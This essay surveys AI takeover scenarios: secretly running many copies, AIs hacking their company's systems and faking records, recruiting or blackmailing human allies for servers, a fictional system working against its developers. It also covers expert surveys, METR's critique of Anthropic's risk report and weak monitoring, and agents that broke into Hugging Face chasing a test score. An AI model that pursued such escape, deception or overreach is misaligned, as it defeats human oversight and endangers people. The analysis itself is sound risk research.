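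How much AI agents achieve with their compute still depends on how they are organised. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams given the same budget as a single agent performed anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse. The Minecraft task needed only one agent, which the team would not have discovered just by having more chips.

Nobody has tested under controlled conditions how very large groups of agents perform. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee and so do without many layers of management. On the assumptions used earlier, one in a thousand of OpenAI's chips could run 85,000 copies of an AI system. If an AI system secretly ran that many copies of itself and each sent a 100-token report to a leader, the leader would have 8.5 million tokens to read, more than most current models can take in at once. Some copies would have to summarise other copies'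 reports, and each summary would leave something out.

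## Takeover scenarios and what experts think of them

Published takeover scenarios differ mainly in where the AI systems get their power. In some, a single AI becomes far more intelligent than any person, while in others, AIs form an enormous workforce. Each scenario has a step that uses compute and a step that depends on people, who may not know they are helping a takeover.

| Scenario | Source of power | What compute does | What people do |
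|---|---|---|---|
| One mind races ahead | Individual intelligence | Runs one system, perhaps on little hardware | Carry out its first physical tasks |
| Copies outnumber people | A huge workforce | Runs hundreds of millions of workers | Provide property and servers |
| AI researchers win trust | Fast research, then official positions | Runs the researchers and their experiments | Keep using the system despite warnings |
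| People hand over their work | Roles that people give up | Makes machine labour cheap | Replace people in one job after another |

### One mind races ahead

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a system that works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then uses money, deception or blackmail to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms crude molecular machines, which build better ones, and the system soon no longer needs people.

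AI has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and it can design new ones, but this hasn't led to any such machinery. Designers still have to make and test their proteins, and many don't work. A much smarter AI would presumably need fewer tests, but the scenario requires it to need hardly any, because each failure means another order and delivery, which give someone another chance to ask questions.

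*Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of essays on the Alignment Forum, defends an updated version. It predicts that a new kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, will overtake language models. Since a brain runs on 20 watts, this AI might need very little hardware. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might also take very little further research. If so, governments could not prevent a takeover by watching the largest data centres. However, the argument depends on a method that nobody has found, and recent progress has mostly come from companies with large numbers of chips.

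Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an AI called Sable that starts on 200,000 chips and works partly through people it pays or deceives. They don't claim to know how a real takeover would happen, but they think humans could be sure of losing a fight with a superintelligence, just as someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

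The chess comparison works well only if the AI system has enough resources. Some chess programs can beat strong amateurs without a queen, but no program can win with only a king. So the dispute is about how many resources an AI system would start with, and whether a clever enough one could get more from the people around it.

### Copies that outnumber people

Karnofsky's scenario, from the Cold Takes essay, does not require superhuman intelligence. He estimates that a company could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

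Their main difficulty would be that most of the servers are in a few places, so people who noticed a revolt could shut them down. The AIs would therefore need a base where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies could rent property and servers in their own names, in return for money or promises, or because of threats.
- The AIs could break into their own company's systems and fake the records, so that they seemed to be working on its products.
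- If they already operated military equipment, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

An AI base with enough weapons and human allies would be dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to a population that waits to revolt until it could succeed.

One objection is that AI systems belonging to many different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would, and that they aim to overthrow humanity, because he wants to show only that such an attack could succeed. His answer depends heavily on the systems siding with each other, but in the experiments on cooperation, even copies of one model sometimes exploited each other. Systems from rival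 companies would also have to plan together unnoticed.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things will go well even if people remain reckless.

### AI researchers that win official trust

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 it runs about 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Together they make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Running the copies and their experiments takes an enormous amount of compute.

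OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. With a Chinese competitor only months behind, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to restrict Agent-4 or keep using it. In one ending, they keep using it, and Agent-4 builds a successor that suits its own goals. The successor gives such good advice that the government lets it into the armed forces and a growing robot industry. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and people remain in control.

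This scenario most resembles the East India Company's rise in Bengal, because the newcomer gets its power from officials who each have a reason to work with it. It also answers Grace's point that a clever system without money or position can't do much, since the officials provide both. But people have a clear chance to stop, because the committee has the evidence in front of it and could decide differently.

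METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far short of a year's progress in a week. The two figures measure different things, but they give some idea of how much faster research would have to become.

### People who hand over their work

In the fourth scenario, no AI system has to plan a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because both depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because she has wages to spend.

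In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. If machines did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would ordinary people's influence on what companies make. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make it harder to go back to human workers.

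In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but no longer decide where the economy is going. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

States that get most of their revenue from oil give a rough idea of how this could work. Several of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its people's labour won't necessarily neglect them. Norwegians still staff the police, the army and the courts, though, and capable machines might take over those jobs.

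Compute matters in this scenario because it determines the price of machine labour. Most firms will keep their human accountant if an AI one costs $40 an hour to run, but probably not if it costs $2. No system needs to be exceptionally intelligent or have more compute than its rivals. People have to cooperate at every step, so they have many chances to change course. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would take them, because each person who held out would be worse off.

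*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Chip factories and power grids depend on stable societies, so unrest over jobs lost to AI could interrupt that progress.

### Experts who doubt a takeover

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about the first scenario in 2008 and remains unconvinced. He thinks technology improves through many small innovations that firms copy and sell to one another, so no project gets far ahead of all the others. He also thinks our ancestors pulled ahead of other animals largely because they could share what they learned. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, which fits his expectation.

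In 2023 Hanson listed what a sudden takeover would require. One system would have to find a far better way of improving itself than anyone else had, and keep improving for a long time without its owners noticing. Its goals would also have to change until it no longer cared whether people survived. He finds the combination very unlikely. *AI 2027* does not require the improvement to go unnoticed, because in its scenario the system's owners notice and carry on.

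Hanson also disagrees about what would count as a disaster. He thinks of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, and points out that our biological descendants will probably have strange values too. Someone who shares this view might expect machines to run the world eventually but not call that a takeover.

Henrich has mostly tried to explain human success, and his theory has clearer implications for AI than any forecast he has made. *Machine Culture*, which he co-wrote, treats machines as new participants in cultural evolution. If ability comes from a collective brain, a solitary superintelligence is the least plausible of the four scenarios. The theory doesn't rule out the second or the third, where large numbers of AI systems share discoveries. It may even make them more worrying, because AI copies can share knowledge much more easily than people can.

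Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects premise 3 of the argument for danger. Like Heylighen, he thinks the wish to dominate comes from our history as a social species and has little to do with intelligence. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and show little interest in ruling one another. The most intelligent people are not usually in charge. He therefore expects engineers to build capable systems that lack this drive. In a public exchange in 2019, Russell replied with the argument from instrumental convergence, which applies even to a robot sent to fetch coffee.

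LeCun also thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2022 he said he thought no model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Models were soon answering such questions correctly, and have since done much harder things. His doubts are more persuasive for robots and household work than for science or programming, where machines could gain power without being able to do physical chores.

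Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on barriers outside the AI system. In all four scenarios, people either give the system access or fail to protect something it is trying to get. A laboratory can check who is ordering DNA, a bank can ask who owns an account, and a government can refuse to let software command weapons. These checks work even if nobody knows the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would find a gap nobody had thought of. The checks are probably most useful against systems somewhat more capable than people. They can work against a gradual loss of control only if people want them.

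The two camps agree on more than their books and essays suggest. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems could do almost everything people do, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon AI that capable will arrive and how fast institutions will adopt it.

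### What surveys have asked

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. Respondents who were asked about the worst outcomes each saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16% |
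| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems | 10% | 19% |

The third version covers only some of the ways AI could lead to disaster, so its answers should have been lower than those to the first, but they were higher. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, just as people may think a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood of any kind. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

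The survey also asked about the feedback loop that *AI 2027* describes. More than half of the respondents thought there was at least an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Few respondents had studied takeover specifically, and their answers are now three years old.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The standard is demanding because a single occupation could delay the date by decades, and an AI system might gain a lot of power without meeting it. The question also covers only AI's ability, not whether it would gain any power.

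None of these questions covers whether an AI system's power would come from compute, accumulated knowledge or official positions, so an engineer who fears the first scenario and a political scientist who fears the fourth could both answer 10%.

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

An earlier study by the same institute comes closer. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't to discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts.

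| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (before discussion) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (after discussion) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

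The last question, which is almost the gorilla comparison, was when AI's power over people would at least match the power people had over other animals in 2023. Both groups expected AI to be better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but the sceptics thought it would take about another 350 years to become dominant. Some sceptics expected physical abilities to matter a lot, or a long tail of tasks to still need people.

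The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the idea that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Those extinctions are weaker evidence about intelligence than the concerned group assumed, because the hunters also had spears, fire and generations of knowledge. But the result for the mammals may have been the same whichever of these advantages killed them.

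The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

The 0.12% and 20% are estimates of existential catastrophe, not of takeover in general. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A world where machines ran everything while eight billion people lived comfortably would not count, and neither would the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The question about displacing humans is too broad, because it doesn't specify whether the result is bad. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether that question would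 include people who chose to follow AI advisers that served them well.

The institute also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best it found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics said demonstrations of these abilities would affect them more than theoretical arguments, and the concerned group would become less worried if several more years passed without one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed part of what the question describes, though they were seeking a test score and not a lasting supply of resources.

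The study had only 22 participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. The study shows how two groups of thoughtful people disagree, but not how common either view is. It also took place shortly after the release of GPT-4, so neither group had seen AI systems prove famous conjectures or break into another company.

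### Low risk because of limited ability

AI companies now publish their own assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several layers of argument, including that the models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably prevent the worst harm.

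Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

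The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after hearing from the company.

The reason a risk is low matters as much as the estimate, because that reason may stop holding. A family may leave the front door unlocked because their toddler can't reach the handle, but they will need a lock when she grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough, to have the goal of causing one and to get past the safeguards, and that the chances are 1%, 10% and 20%. The overall risk is then 0.02%. If the chance that the model is capable enough rises to 50% while the others stay the same, the overall risk becomes 1%, which is 50 times as high.

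The other two chances may also change as models become more capable. A more capable model can probably evade more safeguards, and it may recognise when it is being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. Better training and monitoring could reduce both chances, but METR's review suggests that Anthropic did not yet have strong evidence that they had done so.

Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that models' abilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale. If that happened, more compute could remove the main reason for METR's judgement between one model and the next. A company that relies on its models' limits needs to find out whether a new model has exceeded them before giving it access to the company's own computers.
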